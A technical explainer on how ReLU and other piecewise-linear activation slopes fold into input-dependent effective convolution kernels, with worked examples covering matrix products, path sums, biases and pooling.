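# Input-dependent effective convolutions in convolutional networks with piecewise-linear activations

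## What must one know about convolutions and piecewise-linear activations?

A convolutional network is a neural network used mainly on images. Each of its layers takes a stack of number grids and produces another stack, usually by sliding small grids of weights (kernels) across its input. Training adjusts the weights. The first layer works on the image itself, whose three grids hold the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Each grid that a layer produces is called a feature map, and it holds the values of one output channel at every position for one input image.

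A first-layer kernel has one weight for each colour of each pixel it covers, so it can be shown as a small colour picture of the pattern it responds to. In the image classifiers of *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), most first-layer kernels are "Gabor-like", meaning that they look like striped patches and respond to edges or textures at some angle. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers often publish such pictures for the first layer but seldom look at the weights of other layers. The second layer's weights apply to the channels of the first layer. There may be hundreds of these channels, and a picture of the weights means little to someone who does not know what each channel represents.

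In networks with the most common activation functions, a value deep in the network can be written as a weighted sum of pixels, like a value in the first layer, but the weights change from image to image. A description that holds for all inputs at once is harder to find. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls it "an ambitious hope", partly because a single neuron's contribution depends on the context. Understanding the weighted sum for one image requires only a few facts about convolutions and activations.

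### The convolutional layer

With a single input channel, the layer places a k-by-k kernel over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and writes the sum of the products into the feature map. Then it moves the kernel along and repeats. With several input channels, the kernel has a separate k-by-k slice for each, and the layer adds up the results of all the slices. Finally it adds a bias, which is one learned constant per output channel. The value at row i and column j of output channel o is

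z[o, i, j] = b[o] + Σ w[o, c, u, v] · x[c, s·i + u, s·j + v]

where the sum runs over all input channels c and all kernel positions u and v from 0 to k − 1. A layer with 3-by-3 kernels, two input channels and three output channels therefore has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights and three biases.

The stride s is the distance between neighbouring positions of the kernel. Many layers use padding, a border of zeros p wide around the input, which keeps the feature map from shrinking at every layer. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, derive the width of the feature map by counting the positions at which the kernel fits. For an input of width n, the feature map has width (n + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. A 3-by-3 kernel with s = 2 and p = 1 turns a 5-by-5 input into a 3-by-3 feature map.

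The formula above is strictly a cross-correlation, although it is still called a convolution. In signal processing, a convolution first flips the kernel left to right and top to bottom. According to its documentation, *Conv2d*, the two-dimensional convolution layer in the deep-learning library PyTorch, computes a cross-correlation. Dumoulin and Visin note that the two operations are interchangeable when the network learns its kernels, since training can just as well arrive at the flipped weights. Cross-correlation also makes kernels easier to inspect, because the stored weights have the same orientation as the image.

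### A convolution as a sparse matrix

Suppose one writes the pixels of a 4-by-4 image in a single column of 16 numbers, row after row. A 3-by-3 kernel with weights a to i, stride 1 and no padding fits in four places, and the whole layer becomes a multiplication by this 4-by-16 matrix, which Dumoulin and Visin write out:

```
a b c 0   d e f 0   g h i 0   0 0 0 0
0 a b c   0 d e f   0 g h i   0 0 0 0
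0 0 0 0   a b c 0   d e f 0   g h i 0
0 0 0 0   0 a b c   0 d e f   0 g h i
```

Each of the four rows corresponds to one position in the feature map. Every row contains the same nine weights, placed in the columns for the patch that the kernel covers at that position. The other 28 of the matrix's 64 entries are zero, and the matrix is far sparser for images of realistic size. A larger stride shifts the weights by more than one place from row to row.

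Padding can also be written as a matrix. *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution* (Chaudhry, 2024) multiplies the kernel's matrix by a matrix that inserts the zeros. In the product, the rows for positions near the border lack the weights that would multiply those zeros. With a 3-by-3 kernel and one ring of padding, the corner positions keep only four of the nine weights.

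A layer then computes z = Wx + b, where W is the sparse matrix and b holds the biases. Such a function is called affine, or linear if b is zero. Its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, is W for every image. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that, in training, the forward pass multiplies by W, and the backward pass, which carries derivatives from the outputs back to the inputs, multiplies by W with its rows and columns swapped.

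### Why stacked convolutions collapse into one

If a second convolutional layer follows the first with nothing in between, then

z₂ = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

Two affine layers with no activation between them compute the same function as one affine layer with the matrix W₂W₁. If both layers are convolutions, W₂W₁ is also the matrix of a convolution. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Kohn, Merkh and colleagues, 2021) proves this for one-dimensional inputs without padding. In its smallest example, the kernels (a, b) and (c, d) combine into (ac, ad + bc, bd), which are the coefficients of the polynomial (ax + b)(cx + d). Two kernels (1, −1), each of which takes the difference between neighbouring pixels, combine into (1, −2, 1), which takes the difference of those differences.

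The rule also holds in two or more dimensions, where *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) gives the same proof with a vector of positions in place of a single one. With several channels, one combines the kernels along every route from an input channel through an intermediate channel to the output channel, and adds the results. With padding, the product W₂W₁ is still a single matrix, but its rows for positions near the border can differ from shifted copies of those in the middle. The second layer's padding puts zeros just outside the first feature map, at positions where the first kernel could still have overlapped the image and produced values if it had slid further. The border rows lack the contributions of those values.

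Without activations, a stack of convolutions thus has no more expressive power than a single layer with a larger kernel. In *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks*, Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege (2026) study such stacks because they are easier to analyse, but say that they are not powerful enough for most practical purposes. A stack can even express less than a single layer. Kohn and colleagues show that two kernels of width 2 can only produce a combined kernel (A, B, C) if B² − 4AC is not negative, because the polynomial with these coefficients must split into two real factors. No choice of weights therefore yields (1, 0, 1), which a single kernel of width 3 can represent.

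### The receptive field

The combined kernel is wider than either of its parts. Its width is also the width of the receptive field, the set of input pixels that can affect one value in a feature map. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compute it by working backwards from a single value. If that value depends on r neighbouring values in the output of some layer with kernel width k and stride s, it depends on s·r + (k − s) neighbouring values in that layer's input. Repeating the step down to the image gives

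r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ ⋯ sₗ₋₁

with one term for each layer l. The strides enter because a step of one position in a deep feature map corresponds to a step of several pixels in the image. For the first layer there are no earlier strides and the product is 1.

Three 3-by-3 layers with stride 1 have a receptive field of width r = 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7, so one value after the third layer depends on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. On a colour image with three channels, that makes 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, r = 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. Padding does not change r, though near the border, part of the receptive field lies outside the image. Activations do not change r either, since they act on each value separately.

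Well-known image classifiers have large receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues list widths of 195 pixels for the last feature map of AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50. The input to these networks is usually 224 pixels wide, so a value in ResNet-50's last feature map can depend on the whole image. For VGG-16, a full set of pixel weights for one value would have 212 × 212 × 3 entries, about 135,000, and would make a picture nearly as large as the input.

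The pixels in a receptive field do not all affect the output equally. Araujo and colleagues point out that pixels near the centre reach the output by more paths. In the example with three 3-by-3 layers and one channel per layer, the centre pixel has 49 paths to the output and a corner pixel has one. The size of a receptive field is therefore only an upper limit on the area that matters in practice.

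### Activations as slopes

What keeps a real network from collapsing is the activation, a function that the network applies to each value between one convolution and the next. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values as they are and replaces negative values with zero. He and colleagues write it as one case of a more general function:

f(z) = z if z > 0, and f(z) = a·z if z ≤ 0.

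With a = 0 this is ReLU. With a small fixed a, such as 0.01, it is leaky ReLU, and if the network learns a during training, it is parametric ReLU (PReLU). All three are piecewise-linear activations because their graphs consist of straight pieces. Some papers divide negative inputs by a parameter instead of multiplying them by a slope. In *Empirical Evaluation of Rectified Activations in Convolutional Network* (2015), a leaky ReLU with parameter 100 has slope 0.01 for negative inputs, and one with parameter 5.5 has slope about 0.18.

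Both branches of the formula multiply z by a slope, either 1 or a, and the sign of z determines which. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, uses this form for whole layers, where the activation multiplies a list of values, entry by entry, by a list of slopes. For a given input, the slopes of all the activations in a network make up the network's slope pattern. In a ReLU network each slope is 0 or 1, and many authors call it a gate. At z = 0 the choice of slope is a matter of convention, and the output is zero either way.

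The closer a is to 1, the closer the activation is to the identity function. When He and colleagues trained a 14-layer network with one learned slope per layer, the first layer's slope was 0.681 and most of the deeper layers' slopes were below 0.25. They conclude that the network keeps more information in its early stages and becomes "more nonlinear" with depth.

The slopes prevent the collapse because they depend on the image. Fixed slopes would only rescale the weights. With a ReLU between the two kernels (1, −1) from above, the three pixels (2, 3, 1) yield −1 and 2 after the first layer, 0 and 2 after the ReLU, and −2 after the second layer. If the sign of every pixel is reversed, the first layer yields 1 and −2, the ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, and the output is 1. A fixed weighted sum that gave −2 for the first input would give 2 for the second, so no single kernel reproduces both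 outputs. For either input alone, however, the slopes are known, and one can multiply them into the kernels.

Leaving out the slopes can be misleading. Voss and colleagues often multiply the weights of successive layers together while ignoring the activations, and these "expanded weights" sometimes reveal a simple structure. But the method fails for certain boundary detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. Such a unit responds where fine texture meets a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. Its inputs come from two opposite groups of units, and texture that excites one group inhibits the other. The two contributions cancel in the expanded weights, so texture appears to have no effect on the unit, when it both excites and inhibits the unit, depending on the context. One of the remedies they suggest is to take the derivatives for a particular image, which includes the slopes.

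### Affine regions and attribution maps

Small changes to an image usually leave every activation's slope unchanged. While the slopes stay fixed, each step of the network is a fixed affine function, and the steps combine into one affine function, as they do in a stack of plain convolutions. An affine region is a set of inputs over which the whole network computes one fixed affine function. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, call the largest connected sets of this kind "linear regions", and a deep network can have an enormous number of them. In the three-pixel example, the boundaries lie where the first two pixels are equal and where the last two are equal, because a value entering a ReLU changes sign there.

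The network's Jacobian is constant within each region. Each row corresponds to one output and has one entry per pixel and colour, so it has the shape of an image. A row is therefore a natural starting point for an attribution map, an image that assigns each input pixel a share of responsibility for an output. Aytekin, who uses the older name "saliency map", describes an early method that displays these derivatives as "an input-specific linearization of the entire network", and adds that the resulting maps are often too noisy to explain the decision clearly.

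## How do the activation slopes fold into one convolution per receptive field?

For a given image, one can run the network, record the slope at every activation, and multiply the slopes into the kernels. The derivation is simplest for a network with only convolutions and piecewise-linear activations and no biases. Biases add only a constant for a given image, and the next section covers them along with pooling and other layers.

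Aytekin writes the output of such a network for an image x as

K₍ₙ₋₁₎ ∗ σ(K₍ₙ₋₂₎ ∗ σ( … σ(K₀ ∗ x)))

where K₀ holds the kernels of the first layer, K₁ those of the second and so on, and σ is the activation. Once the slopes are known, σ only multiplies each value by its slope. If a₀ is the list of first-layer slopes and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, then σ(K₀ ∗ x) = a₀ ⊙ (K₀ ∗ x). The second layer multiplies each of these products by a weight. But weight × (slope × value) equals (weight × slope) × value, so the slope can move from the value to the weight:

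K₁ ∗ σ(K₀ ∗ x) = (K₁ ⊙ a₀) ∗ (K₀ ∗ x).

The right-hand side contains no activation, only two weighted sums in a row, and these combine into one. Repeating the step for every layer up to layer i gives Aytekin's formula for what he calls an effective convolution:

K̂ᵢ = (Kᵢ ⊙ aᵢ₋₁) ∗ … ∗ (K₁ ⊙ a₀) ∗ K₀.

Applying K̂ᵢ to the image gives the same values as applying Kᵢ to the previous layer's output. A star between two kernels combines them into a wider kernel, as in polynomial multiplication.

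K̂ᵢ contains only slopes from earlier layers, so the kernels and slopes can be computed in turn without circularity. K₀ gives the first layer's values, whose signs determine a₀. a₀ then determines K̂₁, which gives the second layer's values and so a₁. Aytekin's algorithm alternates in this way between computing effective weights and reading off slopes, and his comparison of networks with decision trees relies on the same alternation.

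### Two layers by hand

Take a one-dimensional image with four pixels, (3, 1, 2, 0), and a network with one channel per layer, stride 1, no padding and ReLU activations. The first kernel is K₀ = [1, −1] and the second is K₁ = [1, 2].

```
image                  3    1    2    0
after K0 = [1, -1]       2   -1    2
slopes                   1    0    1
after ReLU               2    0    2
after K1 = [1, 2]          2    4
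```

At the first position, K₁ covers the slopes 1 and 0. Multiplying its weights by these slopes turns [1, 2] into [1, 0], and combining this with K₀ gives the effective kernel [1, −1, 0]. Applying this kernel to its receptive field, the first three pixels, gives 3 − 1 = 2, which matches the network's output. At the second position, K₁ covers the slopes 0 and 1 and becomes [0, 2]. The effective kernel is then [0, 2, −2], which gives 2·2 − 2·0 = 4 on the pixels (1, 2, 0).

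If every gate were open, both positions would have the kernel [1, 1, −2], the ordinary combination of K₀ and K₁, and their outputs would be 0 and 3.

In this network a gate is open when a pixel is larger than its right-hand neighbour, so the order of the three pixel values p, q and r in the receptive field determines the kernel.

| Pixels in the receptive field | Slopes | Effective kernel |
|---|---|---|
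| p > q > r | 1, 1 | [1, 1, −2] |
| p > q, q ≤ r | 1, 0 | [1, −1, 0] |
| p ≤ q, q > r | 0, 1 | [0, 2, −2] |
| p ≤ q ≤ r | 0, 0 | [0, 0, 0] |

The receptive field (3, 1, 2) belongs in the second row, and (1, 2, 0) belongs in the third. For a patch of rising values, the effective kernel and the output are both zero.

Leaky ReLU works the same way. With a slope of 0.1 for negative values, the slopes in the example are (1, 0.1, 1), and the effective kernels become [1, −0.8, −0.2] and [0.1, 1.9, −2]. These kernels lie between the ReLU kernels and the kernel with all gates open, and their outputs, 1.8 and 3.9, match the network's.

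Real layers have many channels and may have strides larger than 1. The mask a₀ then holds one slope for every hidden channel at every position under the kernel. All output channels share this mask, because they all take the same activations as input. Along one image axis, with strides s₁ and s₂, the value of output channel o at position i depends on the pixel at s₁·s₂·i + m in colour channel c with the weight

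Σ K₁[o, h, u] · a₀[h, s₂·i + u] · K₀[h, c, v]

where the sum runs over all hidden channels h and over all kernel positions u and v with s₁·u + v = m. Without the factor a₀, this would be the ordinary rule for combining two kernels. The factor contains i, so the result can differ from one position to the next.

### Why a third layer needs more than one mask

With two layers, each output position uses only one masked copy of K₁. A third layer makes Aytekin's formula harder to read. Suppose K₂ = [1, 1], which adds the two values 2 and 4. Both are positive, so the second layer's slopes are 1 and K₂ stays the same. The network outputs 6.

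The correct effective kernel is the sum of the two earlier kernels, each placed at its own position on the image. [1, −1, 0] starts at the first pixel and [0, 2, −2] at the second, so their sum is [1, −1, 2, −2]. Applied to the image, this gives 3 − 1 + 4 − 0 = 6.

Treating (K₂ ⊙ a₁) ∗ (K₁ ⊙ a₀) ∗ K₀ as a chain of three ordinary kernels would require a single masked version of K₁, which gives the wrong output. With the version from the first position, [1, 0], the chain gives [1, 0, −1, 0] and an output of 1. With the version from the second position, [0, 2], it gives [0, 2, 0, −2] and an output of 2. Neither matches the correct output of 6, because K₂ takes in two second-layer values that the network computed with different slopes.

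Aytekin's text does allow for this. It says that the equation with a single a holds only for a specific region, that each region has its own a, and that effective convolutions are likewise specific to a receptive field. The formula leaves out the index that would say which mask applies where. With stride 1 and one channel, the full expression for the weight on pixel i + m is

Σ K₂[t] · a₁[i + t] · K₁[u] · a₀[i + t + u] · K₀[v]

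summed over all t, u and v with t + u + v = m. The index of a₀ contains t, the position within K₂. So "K₁ ⊙ a₀" stands for a whole family of masked kernels, one for each place where the third layer needs a value from the second. If a₀ depended on u alone, one could sum over the kernels one after another, and the chain of ordinary convolutions would be right. This happens, for example, when every gate in the receptive field is open.

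A mask is the block of slopes that the next kernel, Kᵢ, covers at one of its positions, so it has the size of Kᵢ. Aytekin instead ties the masks to the regions that Kᵢ₋₁ covers, such as 3-by-3 patches, but each of those regions yields one slope per channel. In a network of three 3-by-3 layers with stride 1, a value after the third layer depends on nine positions in the second. Each position needs its own 3-by-3 mask for every first-layer channel, and the nine masks overlap because they all come from the same 5-by-5 block of slopes.

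### The same result as a product of matrices

Matrices take care of the indexing. Each convolution is a sparse matrix W, as in the previous section, and the slopes of a layer form a matrix D that has them on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Numbering the layers from 1, so that W₁ is the matrix of K₀ and D₁ holds the slopes a₀, the values of layer n before its activation are

zₙ = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … D₁ W₁ x.

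Each row of the product is an effective kernel, with zeros for the pixels outside its receptive field. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, gave an explicit product of this kind for convolutional networks. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, state it for fully connected ReLU networks as a theorem that they credit to Sudjianto and colleagues, then extend it to convolutions. They note that the convolutional version must account for the layer's weight sharing. In the matrix form, the shared weights are the repeated entries in W.

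In the example, the matrices are

```
W1 =  1 -1  0  0       D1 =  1 0 0       W2 =  1 2 0
      0  1 -1  0             0 0 0             0 1 2
      0  0  1 -1             0 0 1
```

and their products are

```
W2 D1 =  1 0 0         W2 D1 W1 =  1 -1  0  0
         0 0 2                     0  0  2 -2
```

Multiplying W₂ by D₁ gives a matrix whose rows are no longer shifted copies of each other. The two rows of W₂D₁W₁ are the effective kernels from before. The third layer's matrix is (1 1), which adds these rows to give (1, −1, 2, −2). D₂ makes no difference here because all its slopes are 1.

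*A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) instead groups each D with the matrix to its right. D₁W₁ is W₁ with its second row set to zero. Each slope scales the whole preceding kernel at one position, whereas in Aytekin's grouping it scales single weights of the kernel that follows. The product is the same, but the slopes are easier to keep track of because each channel has one per position and there are no overlapping masks.

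The full product is also the network's Jacobian at x, unless x lies on the boundary of an affine region. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues, 2019) uses this to write a bias-free ReLU network as f(y) = A(y)·y, where A(y) is the Jacobian at the input y. The Jacobian times the input equals the output here, unlike for most functions, because the network has no additive constants and is linear once the slopes are fixed.

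Mohan and colleagues also prove that multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. No value changes sign, so the slopes and the effective kernels stay the same. For example, the image (6, 2, 4, 0) has the same kernels as (3, 1, 2, 0), and the three-layer network outputs 12 for (6, 2, 4, 0).

### A sum over paths

Multiplying out the matrices gives a sum with one term for every path from a pixel to the output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, define a path as a route that starts at one input and passes through one unit in each layer. They prove that the output of a bias-free, fully connected ReLU network is

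output = Σ (input value) × (product of the gates on the path) × (product of the weights on the path).

A path through ReLU layers is active and contributes to the sum only if all its gates are open. With leaky ReLU, every path stays in the sum, but each negative pre-activation along it multiplies its contribution by the small slope.

The three-layer example has eight paths, because a path uses one of the two weights in each kernel. Each row of this table combines the two paths that differ only in the weight of K₀.

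| Weight in K₂ | Weight in K₁ | First-layer value | Its slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 | 4 |

The four paths in the second and third rows all pass through the same first-layer value, which is negative, so its gate is zero and they contribute nothing. The remaining four paths give the pixels the weights 1, −1, 2 and −2.

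A pixel's effective weight is therefore the sum of the weight products over all active paths that start at it. The number of paths grows quickly. In a network that applies three 3-by-3 layers to a colour image, with 64 channels in each of the first two, a single value after the third layer has 9 × 9 × 9 × 64 × 64 × 3 paths, or about 9 million. Its effective kernel combines them into 147 weights.

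An effective weight of zero can mean that no path from a pixel is active, or that the weights of the active paths cancel. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second case in a small network with two inputs. The inputs have weights −1 and 1 on one path, and −1 and −1 on the other. When both paths are active, the weights sum to −2 and 0, so the second input has an effective weight of zero although both paths use it. These sums are the exact weights that reproduce the output, but Lim and colleagues consider them a drawback for explaining a decision and build their explanations from selected paths instead.

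### Different kernels, but one rule for choosing them

A layer has far more effective kernels than stored kernels. Wan and Choe (2020), in *AdjointBackMap*, give an example with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The third convolutional layer outputs 64 channels of 8 by 8 positions, or 4,096 values, and each value has its own effective kernel with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries (including any zeros outside the receptive field). That makes about 12.6 million numbers for one image, whereas the layer stores 18,432 weights. Wan and Choe also add up the kernels from all positions of a channel, and the sum reproduces the total of that feature map. The kernel [1, −1, 2, −2] is such a sum, since K₂ adds up the two values of the second feature map.

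The kernels differ between positions, but the same rule determines them everywhere. In the two-layer example, the rule is the table that maps the order of three pixels to a kernel, so two positions with the same pixels in their receptive fields have the same kernel.

Adding a pixel of value 5 on the left shifts the old pixels one place to the right and makes the image (5, 3, 1, 2, 0). The first layer now outputs (2, 2, −1, 2), so the slopes are (1, 1, 0, 1) and the effective kernels are [1, 1, −2], [1, −1, 0] and [0, 2, −2]. The first kernel belongs to the new position, and the other two are the old kernels, which have moved one place to the right with their pixels.

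In a network with strides, the argument uses a shift of S pixels, where S is the total stride, the product of all the layers' strides. Shifting the image by S pixels shifts the first layer's values by S/s₁ positions, where s₁ is that layer's stride. The slopes move with the values, because each slope depends only on the sign of its value. Each later layer divides the shift by its own stride, so the last layer's values move by one position. The factors that made up the effective kernel at position i now make up the kernel at position i + 1, so the kernel moves with the value it produces.

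This argument fails for other shifts. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) shows that a convolutional layer with stride s preserves only shifts by multiples of s. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) give an example with the kernel [1, 0, 1], stride 2, and an input that is zero except for the neighbouring values 1 and 2. The output is (0, 1, 1, 0). When the input moves by two places, the output moves by one and becomes (0, 0, 1, 1). When the input moves by one place, the output becomes (0, 0, 2, 2), which contains a value that the original output did not. In a deeper network, such changes could alter the slopes of later activations and therefore the effective kernels.

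In deep classifiers, few shifts are multiples of the total stride. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) gives a total subsampling factor of 60 for InceptionResnetV2, so only one in 3,600 (60²) possible two-dimensional shifts preserves its deep feature maps exactly.

The rule of moving kernels can also fail near the image borders, where padding in the hidden layers can give a patch a different effective kernel from the same patch in the middle. According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), the zeros in a local patch let a network infer how far the patch lies from the border. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) finds that large receptive fields make this information available throughout the image. In ResNet-50, the receptive fields of the last feature map are wider than the usual input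 image, so they all extend past a border. For such a layer, the rule holds exactly only for an image on a larger canvas, where neither the old nor the new receptive field reaches the padding.

### Earlier accounts and other names

Aytekin lists several earlier papers with overlapping results, including the one by Balestriero and Baraniuk. Ye and Sung (2019) give the clearest early description of the spatial side in *Understanding Geometry of Encoder-Decoder CNNs*. They study networks that turn one image or signal into another, such as those for medical image reconstruction. They let the signal wrap around at its ends to avoid special cases at the borders.

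Ye and Sung start with a network without ReLU or pooling, whose filters collapse into one, then add the ReLU back as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones between two convolution matrices. They write that this matrix provides a "spatially varying mask" for the next layer's filter, so the network becomes a cascade of convolutions whose filters vary by position, rather than having one masked kernel per layer. They also attribute part of the network's expressive power to the masks, since one set of trained filters yields many different effective filters.

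Researchers working on other problems have given the same object different names. Mohan and colleagues studied how networks remove noise from photographs, where each row of the matrix shows which noisy pixels the network averages to produce one clean pixel. They call these rows adaptive or equivalent filters, and *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) still uses "input-adaptive filters". Balestriero and Baraniuk studied classifiers, where a class score is the product of the image and one row, plus a bias. They compare computing this score to matching the image against a template for that class.

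| Name | Used by | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Effective convolution | Aytekin | The kernel for one receptive field |
| Adaptive filter, equivalent filter | Mohan and colleagues | The row of the matrix for one output pixel |
| Linear interpreter | Navarrete Michelini and colleagues | The whole network with its slopes fixed; its rows are "receptive filters" |
| Effective hypersurface | Wan and Choe | The kernel for one value, as an array the size of the image |
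| Signal-dependent template | Balestriero and Baraniuk | The row for one class score |
| Local linear model | Villani and McBurney | The affine function for one region; finding it is called "unwrapping" |

Several papers on interpretable networks call a network "dynamic linear" if its output can be written as W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) depends on the input x. This includes networks that are not piecewise linear. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) uses the term for layers that compute their own weights from their input, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) calls the entries of W(x) "dynamic weights". In a ReLU network, as *B-cosification* (2024) notes, W(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. In the networks these papers introduce, the weights can change continuously with the image, so the gradient also includes the change in the weights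 and generally differs from W(x).

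## Which network layers can be folded in exactly?

The derivation above covered bias-free convolutions and activations that only multiply by a slope. Trained networks also contain biases, pooling, normalisation and other parts. Folding in such a part for a given image means replacing it with an affine function that gives the same output for that image. All the layers in this table can be replaced this way, but they differ in what must be held fixed.

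| Layer | What it does | What one holds fixed | Is the matrix also the Jacobian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, with any stride or zero padding | Computes weighted sums and adds a bias | Nothing | Yes |
| Average pooling | Averages the values in each window | Nothing | Yes |
| Batch normalisation after training | Shifts and rescales each channel by stored constants | Nothing | Yes |
| Skip connection | Adds an earlier feature map to a later one, or stacks the two | Nothing | Yes |
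| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Multiplies each value by a slope | The slopes | Yes |
| Other piecewise-linear activations | Multiplies each value by a slope and adds an intercept | The slopes and intercepts | Yes |
| Max pooling | Keeps the largest value in each window | The position of each largest value | Yes |
| Instance or layer normalisation | Shifts and rescales values by statistics of the image itself | The standard deviation, and sometimes the mean | No |
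| SiLU, GELU | Multiplies each value by a smooth gate | The gates | No |
| Attention | Averages vectors from many positions, with weights that depend on the input | The weights | No |

A "yes" in the last column means that the affine function gives the right output for every image in the same affine region. A "no" means that it gives the right output for the image itself, but generally not for nearby images.

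### Biases

A bias adds a constant to a layer's values, and the later layers carry that constant forward in the same way as everything else. With biases, a feature-map value is therefore the effective kernel times the pixels, plus a constant r. This constant is the effective bias. Mohan and colleagues call it the net bias, and Navarrete Michelini and colleagues call it the residual and give a formula for it:

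r = Σ Qᵢ b̂ᵢ, with b̂ᵢ = Dᵢbᵢ + cᵢ.

The sum runs over the layers. Dᵢ is again the diagonal matrix of slopes, bᵢ holds the biases of layer i, and cᵢ holds the intercepts of its activations, which are zero for ReLU. Qᵢ is the product of all later layers with their slopes fixed, so Qᵢb̂ᵢ is the contribution of layer i's biases to the output. The formula for a value before the last activation omits that activation's slopes and intercepts.

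In the two-layer example with the image (3, 1, 2, 0), a first-layer bias of 0.5 gives

```
image                  3    1    2    0
after K0 = [1, -1]       2   -1    2
plus 0.5                2.5 -0.5  2.5
after ReLU              2.5   0   2.5
after K1 = [1, 2]         2.5   5
```

The slopes are still 1, 0 and 1, so the effective kernels are still [1, −1, 0] and [0, 2, −2], and they still contribute 2 and 4. The rest of the output, 0.5 and 1.0, is the effective bias. The stored bias passes through an open gate at both positions and is multiplied by a weight of 1 at the first and 2 at the second. A single stored bias becomes a different effective bias at each position because it passes through the same slopes as the pixels.

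The formula also separates the contributions of different layers. Suppose the second layer has a bias of −1, and a third layer with the kernel [1, 1] adds the second layer's two values. These values are now 1.5 and 4, both positive, so the output is 5.5. The pixels contribute 6 to this sum, the first layer's bias contributes 1.5, and the second layer's bias contributes −2.

Biases also affect the kernels, because they can open or close gates. In the two-layer network, a first-layer bias of 1.5 instead of 0.5 raises the middle value from −1 to 0.5. Every gate is then open, so both positions have the effective kernel [1, 1, −2] and the effective bias 4.5. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue that biases matter for interpretation mainly through this effect on gates, since a constant does not point to any pattern in the image. That is reasonable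 for finding which patterns a unit responds to, but less so for explaining the unit's value, since the effective bias makes up most of the class score in the image classifiers that Navarrete Michelini and colleagues measured.

The effective bias uses the slopes of the original image, so it is not the same as the network's output for a black image, which has its own slopes. If all four pixels are zero and the first-layer bias is 0.5, every gate opens and the output is 1.5 at both positions, whereas the effective bias is 0.5 at the first and 1.0 at the second.

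### Biases as extra inputs

In *AdjointBackMapV2*, Wan and Choe (2021) avoid the constant by collecting all the biases of a trained network into one list and appending it to the image as additional input. Their earlier method required a network without biases. In the new method, the layers have no biases of their own, and each layer takes its constants from the list. An effective kernel has one weight for every pixel and one for every bias, and the value is exactly the weighted sum of the pixels and biases.

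In the example, the first-layer bias of 0.5 has weight 1 at the first position and 2 at the second, which again gives 0.5 and 1.0. Scaling the image and the bias to a quarter of their values scales every value in the network to a quarter as well. No signs change, so the kernels stay the same. Wan and Choe prove this for ReLU and leaky ReLU. They use it in their test by computing the kernels at one eighth of the extended input and applying them to the full extended input.

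They tested three small image classifiers, two of them with skip connections, on 10,000 images. In every layer they checked, the effective kernels reproduced more than 99.97% of the values to within 1%. They attribute the remaining differences to rounding, since the two methods add the numbers in a different order. When a value is close to zero, even a tiny rounding error can exceed 1% of it.

A variant with shorter formulas appends a single input that is always 1. Satkiewicz and colleagues use it, as does *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025). Each layer's matrix gains a column that holds its biases and a row that passes the 1 on to the next layer. In the final matrix product, the weight of the extra input is the whole effective bias, so this variant no longer separates the contributions of individual biases.

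### Activations with an intercept

ReLU, leaky ReLU and parametric ReLU each have two linear pieces that lie on lines through the origin, so a slope is enough to describe each piece. Other piecewise-linear activations have pieces that also need an intercept. For example, ReLU6 is a ReLU capped at 6, so its top piece has slope 0 and intercept 6.

Monke and colleagues cover such activations in RENTT, their method for converting a network into an equivalent decision tree. They write each piece as a slope times the input plus an offset, where the offset is

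Δ = f(z) − f′(z)·z.

The offset Δ is zero for ReLU and 6 − 0·8 = 6 for ReLU6 at z = 8. These offsets are the intercepts cᵢ in the formula for the effective bias, and later layers carry them forward along with the biases. Monke and colleagues note that some earlier work on such conversions left out offsets or biases.

The equation f(z) = z·f′(z) holds only for linear pieces whose lines pass through the origin. For other pieces, leaving out the intercept gives wrong values. For ReLU6 at z = 8, for example, f(z) is 6 but z·f′(z) is 0. Wan and Choe mistakenly state that the equation holds for any piecewise-linear activation, and conclude that their method covers all of them. Their experiments used only ReLU and leaky ReLU, so the mistake does not affect their results.

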